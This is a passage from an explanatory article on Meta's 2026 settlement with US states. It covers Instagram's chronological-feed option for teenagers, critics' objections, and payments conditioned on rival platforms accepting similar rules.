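American states have got further with Instagram by negotiating. On 26 August 2026, just over a week into a trial in California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brought the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The states had accused Meta of building addictive features and misleading the public about their safety (Office of the Attorney General of Maryland, *Attorney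 General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The main agreement needed a federal court's approval.

Instagram began introducing the first changes in December. Users aged 13 to 17 can replace the Home feed, the Reels feed or both with posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Parents who supervise an account can make this the default, though the teenager can still get to the ranked feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Only US teenagers have this choice, according to the headline of Bell (2026), *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*.

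A reverse-chronological feed is a more thorough change than a survey term, because it doesn't predict engagement at all. It also ends, so if the student follows six football accounts, he will run out of new clips and might get to bed. But Instagram may have suggested those six accounts to him, and he has to choose the chronological feed at a moment when he is thinking about the exam.

In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called the feed provision "a major missed opportunity." She said that few people change default settings and that many dislike chronological feeds. She would rather have let users build a recommender from topics and people they pick. Her point about defaults is strong, but it is less certain that many people dislike chronological feeds. The Twitter users in Milli's audit liked their chronological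 feed almost as much as the ranked one, though they were adults and judged only ten tweets from each.

Critics also complain that the states used an agreement to obtain some changes that courts might have struck down as unconstitutional if a legislature had ordered them. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that users may have no legal way to contest the terms. She also worries that checking ages will lead Meta to collect more data about everyone. A teenager who chooses a feed without recommendations because she wants Meta to know less about her may therefore have to give it proof of her age.

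### Would people leave for a rival?

Meta suggests that users might move to other apps. In an open letter to TikTok and YouTube, which Platformer quotes, the company wrote of the new protections that "we cannot do it alone". There is some evidence for this concern. In the 2020 election experiment, Instagram users with a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. If everyone whose feed became less gripping moved to another app, a company that made its feed less gripping would lose money without helping its users sleep much more.

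A rule that binds every company removes that risk. Students in Bursztyn's study were similarly more willing to give up TikTok if their classmates did too. The settlement is meant to create such a rule through conditional payments. Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms and penalties, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). TikTok has since made a comparable deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

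Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its competitors. The arrangement may well protect some teenagers, but it also lets Meta influence which features its rivals must change. A feed limited to followed accounts would hurt TikTok more than Facebook, because TikTok grew by showing people videos from strangers.
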